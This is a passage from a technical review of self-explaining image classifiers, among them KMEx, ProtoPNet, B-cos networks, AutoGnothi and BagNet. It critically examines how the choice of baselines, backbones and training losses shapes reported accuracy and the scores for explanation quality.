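| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.4* |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.4 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.7* |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 93.8* |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 83.0* |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
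| CelebA (faces) | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.6 |

KMEx stays within 0.3 points of its black box on every dataset. ProtoPNet ranges from 1.8 points ahead on SVHN to 3.7 points behind on STL-10. Gautam and colleagues write that FLINT is significantly worse than the black box on all seven datasets, but in their table it is 0.8 points ahead on QuickDraw.

The paper's main text describes ResNet-34 as the encoder for all models. According to the appendix, ProtoVAE kept its original, smaller encoder on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, because it could not converge on some of them with a larger one. Its 2.6-point deficit on CIFAR-10 therefore combines the effects of architecture and design. The 2022 experiments include the missing baseline, an ordinary classifier on the small encoder. It scored 83.9% and ProtoVAE scored 84.6%, so the design did not reduce accuracy there. ProtoVAE's later score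 of 83.0% came from a different setup, with half as many prototypes and no colour changes to the training images.

The choice of encoder also reverses the ranking of ProtoVAE and ProtoPNet. In 2022, Gautam and colleagues used the small encoder for all the models on CIFAR-10, and ProtoVAE beat ProtoPNet by 84.6% to 67.8%. In the later table, ProtoPNet has an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34 and leads by 1.9 points. ProtoVAE fell to 80.5% when given a larger network, a pretrained ResNet-18. Requiring a shared backbone would thus favour one design or the other, depending on the backbone.

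The accuracy gap between a self-explaining model and its black box is steadier when the two share weights. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) repeats the STL-10 comparison and reports 86.1% for the ordinary ResNet-34, 85.6% for KMEx and 72.7% for ProtoPNet. All three scores are lower than before, but KMEx is still within half a point of its black box, while ProtoPNet's gap has grown from 3.7 points to 13.4. Part of that growth may come from using ProtoPNet with part prototypes. KMEx's gap is less sensitive to such differences in set-up because changes in the encoder's quality affect both KMEx and its black box.

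### One architecture, different features

To find out how far each self-explaining model departs from the black box, Gautam and colleagues compared attribution maps. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that passes a class score back through the network to the pixels. For each pixel they took the largest absolute value across the colour channels, then divided by the total so that every map added up to 1. If e(i) is pixel i's share of the self-explaining model's map and b(i) is its share of the black box's map, the divergence is

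D = Σ e(i) log( e(i) / b(i) ).

The measure is zero only when the two normalised maps are identical. On MNIST, its average over 100 test images was 0.130 for KMEx, 0.656 for ProtoVAE, 0.696 for FLINT and 0.749 for ProtoPNet. On CIFAR-10, the values were 0.117, 0.605, 0.739 and 0.896, in the same order.

KMEx uses exactly the black box's encoder, so the 0.130 divergence between their maps comes from the new head alone. FLINT and ProtoPNet also use the black box's ResNet-34 architecture and start from ImageNet weights, but their maps diverge more than five times as much. Most of the extra divergence probably comes from training, which gave their encoders different features. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, ProtoVAE diverges less than FLINT and ProtoPNet, although Gautam and colleagues attribute its divergence to its unusual architecture. A shared backbone architecture is therefore a poor guide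 to whether two models rely on the same features.

A useful control would be the divergence between two ordinary ResNet-34s trained from different random seeds. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.7 comes from the interpretable designs and how much from variation between training runs.

Gautam and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it measures agreement with the black box, not correctness as defined here. A self-explaining model that relies on different pixels from the black box would score badly even if its explanations identified those pixels exactly. KMEx is almost certain to score well because it uses the black box's encoder, so its low divergence is weak evidence that its explanations are better. In a separate test, Gautam and colleagues replaced the least relevant pixels with noise and tracked the probability of the predicted class. KMEx scored about the same as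 its black box on MNIST (0.401 against 0.397, higher being better), while ProtoPNet scored 0.572. They conclude that KMEx does not make explanations more robust on its own.

### Ghosted prototypes

Comparing accuracy also doesn't reveal which prototypes contribute little. Gautam and colleagues call a prototype "ghosted" if it is never the most similar prototype for any training image. ProtoPNet and KMEx both score 99.4% on MNIST, but 61% of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes are ghosted and none of KMEx's are. On CelebA, ProtoPNet scores 98.1% and KMEx 98.3%, but almost 70% of ProtoPNet's 40 prototypes are ghosted. Someone who studied all of ProtoPNet's prototypes to understand how it classifies images would spend much of the time on ghosted ones.

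KMEx's perfect result is again close to guaranteed, because k-means places each prototype at the centre of a group of training images. The definition of ghosting also suits KMEx's head, which uses only the nearest prototype. ProtoPNet's head adds up all the similarities, so a ghosted prototype can still raise or lower a score. Deleting the ghosted prototypes and counting the changed predictions would show how much they matter.

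ProtoVAE's ghosting rate is at most 1.2% on the four datasets where it used its small encoder, and between 34% and 64% on the three where it used ResNet-34. The encoder may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ. But a benchmark that reported only the ResNet-34 results would make it seem that ProtoVAE has a high ghosting rate in general.

### What the explanation leaves out

KMEx explains a prediction by showing that the whole image resembles another image. This is less specific than ProtoPNet, which matches parts of images, and more specific versions of KMEx lose more accuracy. On CUB-200, ordinary KMEx scored 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for its black box. When Gautam and colleagues gave each of the 49 grid positions its own nearest prototype and let the positions vote, accuracy fell to 70.0%. Boubekki and Clemmensen's version of the same idea scored higher, at 75.2%, compared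 with 79.1% for its black box. When they added features from two earlier blocks of the network to get more detailed maps, accuracy dropped to 52.8%. The encoder was frozen throughout, so these losses come from the way each version explains and classifies.

They may still overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to provide part-based explanations, because the encoder was not trained with the new head. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by land use, *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) reports 94.5% for a black box, 87.0% for a prototype network on a frozen pretrained encoder, and 91.7% when training also updated the encoder. Freezing the encoder accounts for 4.7 of the 7.5 points lost.

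Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, chose the frozen comparison for this reason. They compared their prototype-based classifier of endoscopy images with standard classifiers on the same frozen features. They left out prototype networks trained end to end because including them would "conflate feature quality with the effect of backbone adaptation". Their classifier came within a few points of the better standard classifiers when the encoder had been pretrained on endoscopy images, but the gap was wider with ImageNet pretraining. The performance lost by using an interpretable head therefore depends on the encoder's weights, even when both classifiers share them.

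Like other prototype heads, KMEx leaves the layers beneath it unexplained. To show which pixels matter, it has to fall back on relevance propagation.

### Whether KMEx is post hoc

Gautam and colleagues insist that KMEx is not a post-hoc method, because it computes its predictions differently from the original network. They are right when KMEx itself is deployed, since the distances to the prototypes fully determine its output. But someone who keeps the original ResNet-34 and consults KMEx for explanations is using it post hoc, and the two models' predictions may differ. With accuracies of 85.6% and 85.3% on CIFAR-10, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of the images. The true figure is probably near the low end, but the accuracies alone don't establish this.

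In 2026, Clemmensen and Boubekki, a co-author of the KMEx paper, adopted the label "post-hoc self-explanation". They also proved that an ordinary convolutional classifier already fits a common definition of a prototype model. Averaging the features over the grid and then multiplying by a class's weights gives the same score as multiplying at each position and then averaging. The weights can therefore serve as a prototype, with multiplication as the measure of similarity. *TTE-CAM* (2026) builds on a similar rearrangement. It replaces a trained network's head with layers that start from the original weights and produce a map for each class, and the model computes its prediction from these maps.

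If this were enough to make a model self-explaining, the accuracy loss would be zero by definition. Boubekki and Clemmensen object that the ordinary weights make poor prototypes. The weights' average cosine similarity to images of their own class was only about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for KMEx with one prototype per class. An ordinary head's weights can separate a class from the others without resembling its members.

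### AutoGnothi: leaving the prediction untouched

AutoGnothi, the method in *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), also freezes a trained model, here a transformer, but keeps its classification head. It adds a small side network that uses the transformer's internal features to estimate a Shapley value for each part of the input. This value is the average change in the output when that part is added to a subset of the other parts, taken over all such subsets. Computing it exactly would take too many runs of the model, so AutoGnothi trains a second side network to imitate the classifier on partly hidden inputs, and uses that imitation to train the first.

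For ViT-base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, the side network that produces explanations has 2.4 million trainable parameters, compared with 105 million for an earlier method that trains a separate explainer. Prediction and explanation together take 53 milliseconds instead of 95. Accuracy can't fall because the original weights never change.

The paper argues for freezing the encoder because, after full fine-tuning, one can no longer be sure that the explanation concerns the same model, a version of the ship of Theseus problem. It supports this argument with an experiment on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Training one ViT-base to predict and explain at once lowered accuracy by 4.0%, and the two tasks often pulled the weights in conflicting directions. The explanations also got worse, as their score on the deletion test, where lower is better, rose by 0.142.

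That conflict can't be the whole reason for the worse explanations. Freezing the encoder and training only an explanation head removed the conflict, yet the deletion score still rose by almost the same amount, 0.141. AutoGnothi's advantage over that version must come from the side network, which can adapt features from every layer for explanation.

AutoGnothi calls its model self-interpretable, but removing the side network would leave every prediction unchanged, so by the definition used here it is an efficient post-hoc explainer that shares features with the model it explains. It preserves the original predictions and has to estimate the explanation, whereas KMEx changes the predictions slightly so that they follow from the explanation.

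## B-cos networks: the same architecture with its layers replaced

In a B-cos network, unlike in KMEx, every layer is part of the explanation. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the design. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to more architectures and compared each B-cos network with a standard network of the same architecture. The two networks in each pair still differ in their weights, loss and input encoding, and whether the B-cos network is reported as more or less accurate depends on the choice of baseline.

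### How a B-cos layer works

A standard unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights, the output is

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w),

where cos(x, w) is their cosine similarity. Large weights can produce a large output even if they point in a very different direction from the input. A B-cos unit prevents this by rescaling the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplying the result by a power of the cosine:

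B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

The size of the output is therefore ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B, which reaches its maximum of ‖x‖ only when the weights and the input are perfectly aligned. A higher exponent B penalises poor alignment more heavily. A unit with a cosine of 0.9 produces three times the output of one with a cosine of 0.3 when B = 1, and nine times as much when B = 2, the usual setting. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

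For any one image, the cosine factor in each unit is just a number. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, although the matrix differs from image to image. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network:

f(x) = W̃_L ⋯ W̃_2 W̃_1 x = W(x) x.

W(x) has one row per class, with a weight for every input value. Multiplying each weight in a class's row by its input value and summing over the colour channels at each pixel gives an attribution map whose values sum exactly to that class's logit. The same calculation works for units in the middle of the network, and *FaCT* (2025) uses it to compute how much each learned concept contributes to each logit.

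Many standard networks also produce an exact sum. They use ReLU, an operation that turns negative values into zero, and reduce to one matrix per image plus a bias term. According to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the B-cos method to networks that process graphs, the weights in a B-cos network's matrix align with the input, which is not generally true of ReLU networks. The row for a class in a B-cos network's matrix often resembles the object in the photograph.

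An exact sum also does not show what would happen if the input changed. Suppose a single B-cos unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1). The cosine between the weights and the input is about 0.71, which is also the output. The B-cos map attributes all of it to the first input and none to the second, whose weight is zero. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 1, because the input is then perfectly aligned with the weights. Input × Gradient, a post-hoc method that multiplies each input by its gradient, assigns the two inputs 1.06 and −0.35, which also add up to 0.71. So even for one unit, two maps can both sum exactly to the output while only one of them shows that an input matters.

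### What else has to change

A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, so a pixel map can't account for it. In B-cos ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 with certain normalisation layers (which rescale features to make training easier), Böhle and colleagues found that biases made up most of the difference between the two highest class scores. They therefore removed all biases from their convolutional networks. Their transformers still add position information to each image patch, so the pixel map for those networks is not quite complete.

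The input also has six channels instead of three, with each pixel encoded as [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b]. In the usual encoding, a black pixel is three zeros and can't contribute to any score. The extra channels remove this bias towards bright pixels. They also give every colour its own direction, so researchers can display the weights as a colour picture.

B-cos networks also train with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Standard classifiers usually train with softmax cross-entropy, which converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Binary cross-entropy rewards a high score for the correct class whatever the other scores are, whereas softmax cross-entropy only requires that score to be higher than the others.

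Binary cross-entropy led some B-cos networks trained on ImageNet to take positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, and to use the object mainly to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps accurately reflected this behaviour, so they highlighted the edges. Böhle and colleagues corrected this by changing the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

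### Accuracy against two baselines

For the main comparison, Böhle and colleagues trained eleven convolutional B-cos networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (100 for ResNeXt-50). The first baseline was each standard network's accuracy as published by the software library torchvision. For the second, they retrained the standard networks without biases in the convolution and normalisation layers. The paper reports differences from the B-cos accuracy, and the table below converts them into accuracies in per cent.

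| Network | B-cos | Standard, published | Standard, without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 73.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
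| DenseNet-201 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

B-cos trails the published baseline on all eleven networks, by 1.1 points on average. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, 0.2 points. Against the baselines without biases, B-cos leads on nine of the eleven, and its ResNet-50 is 2.4 points ahead. The B-cos score is the same in both comparisons, so the change of sign comes entirely from the baseline:

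75.9 − 76.1 = (73.5 − 76.1) + (75.9 − 73.5) = −2.6 + 2.4 = −0.2.

Böhle and colleagues describe the second comparison as putting the models "on an equal footing", since B-cos networks have no biases either. It shows what the other B-cos changes do to a network that already lacks biases, but not the full effect on accuracy of making a network self-explaining. B-cos networks omit biases because the explanation would otherwise be incomplete, so any accuracy lost by omitting them is part of that effect. An ordinary black box doesn't need to omit them, so the relevant figure for ResNet-50 is −0.2.

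The +2.4 also depends on how well the baselines without biases were trained, and some of those runs probably went badly. Without biases, ResNet-101 scores 70.1%, which is lower than both ResNet-50 and ResNet-34, and DenseNet-161 scores lower than DenseNet-121. The larger network scores higher in each of these comparisons when the baselines have biases, and also among the B-cos networks. Elsewhere in the paper, Böhle and colleagues say that biases improve accuracy only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with ResNet-101 losing 7.3 points without them. The median B-cos lead over the baselines without biases is only 0.3 points.

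The −0.2 figure depends on an old training recipe. With a 600-epoch recipe and more data augmentation, the B-cos ResNet-50 reaches 79.5% and the B-cos ResNet-152 reaches 80.2%. The standard versions gain more from these changes, so B-cos is 1.4 points behind on ResNet-50 and 2.1 behind on ResNet-152. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the gap is 5.0 points. Böhle and colleagues expect that gap to shrink with more tuning, because ConvNeXt's designers had optimised the recipe for their network. This is plausible, since a shared recipe can favour one of the models.

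Böhle and colleagues controlled training more closely for vision transformers, training both the standard and B-cos networks under the same 90-epoch protocol. The B-cos version scored 10.3 points lower than the standard one at the smallest size, 5.2 lower at the next, 0.9 lower at the base size and 0.7 lower at the largest. With four convolutional layers in front of the transformer, the B-cos version scored 5.3 points lower at the smallest size and 0.3 higher at the base size.

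An experiment on CIFAR-10 comes closest to isolating the effect of alignment. Böhle and colleagues trained one nine-layer network with different values of B, adjusting only some scaling constants to keep training stable. Accuracy was 93.5% with B = 1, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. The explanations located objects markedly better as B increased. At the usual setting, B = 2, alignment lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on this small dataset.

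### The grid pointing game and its two controls

To score explanations, Böhle and colleagues used the grid pointing game. They arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid, gave the grid to the network as one picture, and computed an attribution map for each of the nine classes. If A⁺(p) is the positive attribution at pixel p, the score for the class in cell i is

L_i = Σ_{p in cell i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{all p} A⁺(p).

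A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 11%, and one that places it all in the correct cell scores 100%. The test used 500 grids for each model, built from the images that the model had classified correctly and most confidently, so two models can be tested on different images.

The game measures localisation, which is evidence of correctness only if each class's score depends only on its own cell. If a neighbouring image also affects the score, an exact map will show this and lose points, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. Deletion tests on FunnyBirds and ImageNet check correctness more directly.

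Böhle and colleagues compared the B-cos maps with post-hoc methods applied to both the standard networks and the B-cos networks. The table shows the results for integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the real image and the blank one.

| Network | B-cos network, own map | B-cos network, integrated gradients | Standard network, integrated gradients |
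|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.3 | 57.7 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | 91.8 | 42.5 | 24.1 |

On ResNet-50, the B-cos network with its own map leads the standard network with integrated gradients by 63.3 points. The middle column divides that lead into two parts:

90.2 − 26.9 = (57.5 − 26.9) + (90.2 − 57.5) = 30.6 + 32.7.

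Integrated gradients score 30.6 points higher on the B-cos network than on a standard one, and the B-cos map scores another 32.7 points higher than integrated gradients on the B-cos network. Nearly half of the total 63.3-point lead therefore comes from the network and its training, though someone who saw integrated gradients tested only on standard networks might credit all of it to the explanation method.

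Only the test on the B-cos network can show that the built-in map locates evidence better than a post-hoc map of the same model. The weights, predictions and test images are identical, so only the explanation method differs. Because this control uses a single network, it needs no shared backbone, and researchers can run it on BagNet or any other exempt design if the post-hoc method works on that architecture. The control does not help a user decide whether to replace a standard classifier, because it does not measure how well post-hoc methods explain that classifier.

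A post-hoc method may also suit one network better than another. GradCAM, which weights the last grid of features by its effect on the class score, did well on most of the networks but worse on the B-cos VGG than on the standard one. Böhle and colleagues suspect the B-cos layers in VGG's large head disrupt its gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for each kind of layer, and no rules exist for B-cos layers. A low score for a post-hoc method on a self-explaining model can therefore mean the method fits the architecture poorly.

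The choice of explanation method also matters for standard networks. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) argues that the weights of standard pretrained networks already align with the input to a meaningful degree, and it changes only the backward calculation to show this alignment. If so, part of the measured advantage of B-cos over standard networks may come from weak post-hoc methods.

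### The loss as a confound

The standard networks in this comparison differed from the B-cos networks in their loss as well as their layers. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the loss matters for explanations. It froze standard and B-cos ResNet-50 backbones, pretrained in several ways, and trained two linear heads on each, one with softmax cross-entropy and one with binary cross-entropy. MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO pretrain a backbone without labels. The table gives grid pointing game scores for explanations from relevance propagation on the standard networks and from the built-in map on the B-cos networks.

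| Pretraining | Standard, softmax | Standard, binary | B-cos, softmax | B-cos, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 32 | 15 | 87 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 | 48 | 81 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 43 | 71 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 43 | 80 |

Changing the loss for this one layer raised every score in the table by at least 18 points. Accuracy barely changed; the supervised standard network scored 75.5% with softmax cross-entropy and 75.6% with binary cross-entropy. On that network, GradCAM's score rose from 16% to 42%, and the score for integrated gradients rose from 14% to 28%. But on standard networks pretrained without labels, GradCAM and Input × Gradient did not consistently improve.

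The reason is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, which changes the attribution maps but not the predictions or the loss. In an example from Gairola and colleagues, two heads that differed only in this way made identical predictions, but relevance propagation scored 65.7% on one and 11.9% on the other. Binary cross-entropy penalises such a shift because raising the score of a wrong class increases the loss.

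With supervised pretraining, a B-cos network trained with binary cross-entropy would lead a standard network trained with softmax by 78 points in localisation (87% to 9%). Training the standard network's head with binary cross-entropy too cuts the lead to 55 points. With DINO pretraining and the same loss for both, the standard network localises better (92% to 80%) and is more accurate (70.6% to 67.5%). The B-cos design is therefore not necessary for a high score in this game, although the standard network's relevance map is still post hoc, and localising well does not make it an exact account of the computation.

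The results also complicate the control that compares explanation methods on the same B-cos network. With supervised pretraining and binary cross-entropy, integrated gradients scored 86%, one point below the built-in map. With softmax, integrated gradients scored 24% and the built-in map 15%. In the 2023 experiments, the built-in map of the B-cos ResNet-50 led integrated gradients by almost 33 points. Running both methods on one network rules out architecture as the cause of a difference, but the size of the difference can still depend on the network's training. The two papers used different heads and training settings, and either could explain why their results differ.

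Gairola and colleagues also put small B-cos heads on standard backbones. On the DINO backbone, replacing the linear head with a three-layer B-cos head raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the score for integrated gradients from 70% to 89%. A partly B-cos model can therefore be built on a frozen backbone, but its built-in explanation then covers only the head.

### Converting trained networks

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, started from the weights of an existing standard network. They first rewrote the network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, which leaves its output unchanged. To accept six colour channels, for instance, the first layer assigns half of each red weight to r and the negative of that half to 1−r. They kept the ReLU operations and did not rescale the weights to length 1. They then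 set B to 2 and the biases to zero, which changes the output, and fine-tuned the network to recover its accuracy.

Across twelve architectures, the converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. Ten of them matched the accuracy of the from-scratch version before fine-tuning ended, on average 5.2 times faster. The other two, both large transformers with convolutional layers in front, did not match it. The speedup counts only fine-tuning epochs, not the training of the original network. That is reasonable for someone who can download the weights, but it does not mean that B-cos training takes less compute overall.

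Five of the twelve converted networks also beat the standard network they came from. For ResNet-50, the result depended on the starting weights. Torchvision offers two sets, one from an older training recipe and one from longer training with more augmentation. Conversion raised accuracy by 0.4 points with the older weights, from 76.1% to 76.5%, and lowered it by 3.6 points with the newer ones, from 80.9% to 77.3%.

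Neither figure isolates the effect of B-cos. The converted networks trained for up to 90 more epochs than their baselines, which may explain the small gain. The fine-tuning recipe may also have undone some of the benefit of the newer weights. Fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50 from the same weights, with the same settings and for the same number of epochs, would separate these effects from those of the new layers.

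In a smaller experiment, Arya and colleagues fine-tuned a converted ResNet-18 with and without biases. Accuracy was 71.2% with biases and 71.5% without, while removing them raised localisation from 47.2% to 87.6%. Removing biases therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least when training starts from good weights. This makes it more likely that the large accuracy losses in the 2023 baselines without biases came from poor training.

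Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description. The converted model was more accurate at classifying images without task-specific training than a simpler alternative, which used a linear layer to map a frozen B-cos network's features to CLIP's. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) uses B-cos networks to generate images, and researchers have also built B-cos language models.

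### B-cos against a network trained to ignore distractions

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, compared B-cos with their own method, DiET, which also changes a network to make it easier to explain. DiET starts from a trained black box and keeps its architecture. It alternates between searching for the smallest set of pixels that preserves each prediction and fine-tuning the network to give the same output when a uniform colour covers all the other pixels.

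One test used Hard MNIST, in which a large digit appears on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. The correct explanation is the large digit's pixels. Bhalla and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of pixels shared by the explanation and the digit by the number in either. B-cos scored 0.465 and DiET 0.461, a negligible difference given standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.08 across images.

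Bhalla and colleagues erased the pixels that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy fell. DiET did much better than B-cos on this test. But DiET trains its network to withstand this kind of erasure, so its score reflects the robustness of the network as well as the quality of the explanation. B-cos can also score worse because removing a pixel can still change the output when the map shows no contribution from it, as in the two-input example above.

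On chest X-rays, Bhalla and colleagues added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image, so that they knew what the classifier relied on. DiET's overlap with the patch was 0.821. B-cos has no score because they could not get a B-cos network to converge on this dataset. That failure is evidence that B-cos was hard to train in that setting, but it can't be used to judge B-cos explanations.

The starting points may also have been unequal. DiET began with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but the DiET paper does not give the B-cos network's architecture or initial weights. It cites the 2022 version of B-cos, in which Böhle and colleagues had removed the normalisation layers that make training easier. A ResNet-18 converted to B-cos would be a better baseline because it could start from the same weights as DiET, but Arya and colleagues did not publish their conversion method until a year after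 the DiET paper.

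## FunnyBirds: one backbone for every method that can use it

FunnyBirds scores 24 combinations of network and explanation method with the same set of measures, whereas papers that introduce a self-explaining design usually test it against a few other methods. It names the network in each combination, so readers can apply a stricter or looser rule about which backbones are comparable to the same results and see how the ranking changes.

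### Birds with removable parts

Deleting pixels from a photograph makes it look unlike anything in the training data, so a model's output may change because the image is strange rather than because the pixels mattered. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by rendering their own birds. They modelled 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which can combine in 2,592 ways, and drew 50 combinations at random as species. The images vary in viewpoint and lighting, and have unrelated objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

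The software can redraw any bird with any part removed, such as the beak. To get the networks used to such images, Hesse and colleagues removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the 50,000 training images. A bird with no tail may fit several species, so during training every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct.

The benchmark also has to compare different types of explanation, such as attribution maps and prototypes, so it uses "interface functions" to turn any explanation into statements about the five parts. One function gives each part an importance score. For an attribution map, this is the sum of the values inside the part's outline. The other lists the parts that the explanation marks as important. For an attribution map, these are the parts whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. For ProtoPNet, each prototype adds its similarity, multiplied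 by its weight for the species, to the area inside a box around the matching patch.

### How the scores work

Correctness measures whether an explanation ranks the parts by how much they matter. The benchmark removes each part in turn and records how far the species' logit falls. If ρ is the rank correlation between those falls and the explanation's importance scores, averaged over the 500 test birds, then

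correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2.

An explanation that ranks the parts at random scores about 0.5, and one that always ranks them backwards scores 0. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different species highlight different parts. The benchmark picks one species that shares exactly two parts with the bird, such as the beak and tail, and another that shares two different parts, such as the wings and feet. The explanation for the first species should give the beak and tail more importance than the explanation for the second does, and the wings and feet less. Random explanations again score about 0.5.

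Completeness combines four tests of the list of important parts. The listed parts should be enough to identify the species. Keeping only them should leave the prediction unchanged, and removing them should change it. A list of all five parts would do well on these three tests, so the fourth lowers the score for listing any part whose removal reduces the logit by less than 5%. The fourth test counts for half of the completeness score, and the other three make up the rest.

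The mean explainability score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Accuracy is reported beside it but does not enter the mean.

### The backbone rule and its exceptions

FunnyBirds uses VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 for post-hoc methods that work on any network, only ViT-B/16 for two methods made for transformers, and ResNet-50 "if applicable" for the remaining models. The mean scores below come from the supplement by Hesse and colleagues, where an asterisk marks slight architectural changes.

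| Explanation | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | |
| GradCAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | |
| Input × Gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | |
| Attention rollout | | | 0.52 | |
| Chefer LRP | | | 0.86 | |
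| B-cos | | 0.82* | | |
| X-DNN | | 0.79* | | |
| ProtoPNet | | 0.48 | | |
| BagNet | | | | 0.90 |

RISE and LIME hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Attention rollout follows a transformer's attention weights through its layers, and Chefer LRP adapts relevance propagation to transformers.

ProtoPNet has no asterisk, although it adds layers of its own after the standard ResNet-50. B-cos earns its asterisk by replacing layers throughout the network. X-DNN makes a smaller change. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, created it by removing the bias terms from ordinary networks. If the other layers are of common types such as convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, the resulting network F satisfies

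F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0,

so halving every input value halves the logit. The gradient is then the same all along the line from a blank image to the real one, so integrated gradients reduce, for input value i, to

x_i × ∂F/∂x_i.

One gradient calculation replaces the usual 20 to 300. Removing the biases from a ResNet-50 variant lowered its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) from 92.6% to 91.1%.

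X-DNN's map is the integrated gradients of a network without biases, so comparing it on FunnyBirds with integrated gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50 changes the network while keeping the explanation method nearly constant. X-DNN scores higher on completeness (0.91 compared with 0.86) but lower on contrastivity (0.87 compared with 0.98), and its mean score is 0.02 lower.

### Why BagNet cannot use ResNet-50

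BagNet is the one exempt design. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it from ResNet-50 by restricting how much of the image each feature can depend on. If h(p) is the list of 2,048 features that the network computes from patch p, w_c is the list of weights for class c, and there are N patches, the logit is

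(1/N) Σ_p w_c · h(p).

In the FunnyBirds version, a patch measures 33 by 33 pixels, less than 2% of the image.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has the same head, and one can write its logit as the same sum. The two models differ in h(p). ResNet-50 mixes information across the image through its many 3 by 3 convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours. BagNet replaces most of these with 1 by 1 convolutions, which use a single position. Putting BagNet's head on the standard backbone would produce an ordinary ResNet-50, so BagNet can't follow the rule. The restriction also makes BagNets slower, because they shrink the feature grid less before the head. In Brendel and Bethge's test, BagNets processed about 155 images a second and ResNet-50 processed 570.

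With this shared head, BagNet's built-in map has almost the same formula as GradCAM. GradCAM weights each feature by the average gradient of the logit, which for this head is w_c / N. At each position on the last feature grid, GradCAM therefore computes w_c · h(p) / N, the same term as in BagNet's sum, and then sets negative values to zero. So the formula accounts for little of the gap between BagNet's score of 0.90 and the 0.69 of GradCAM on ResNet-50. Most of the gap probably comes from the network, including BagNet's finer grid.

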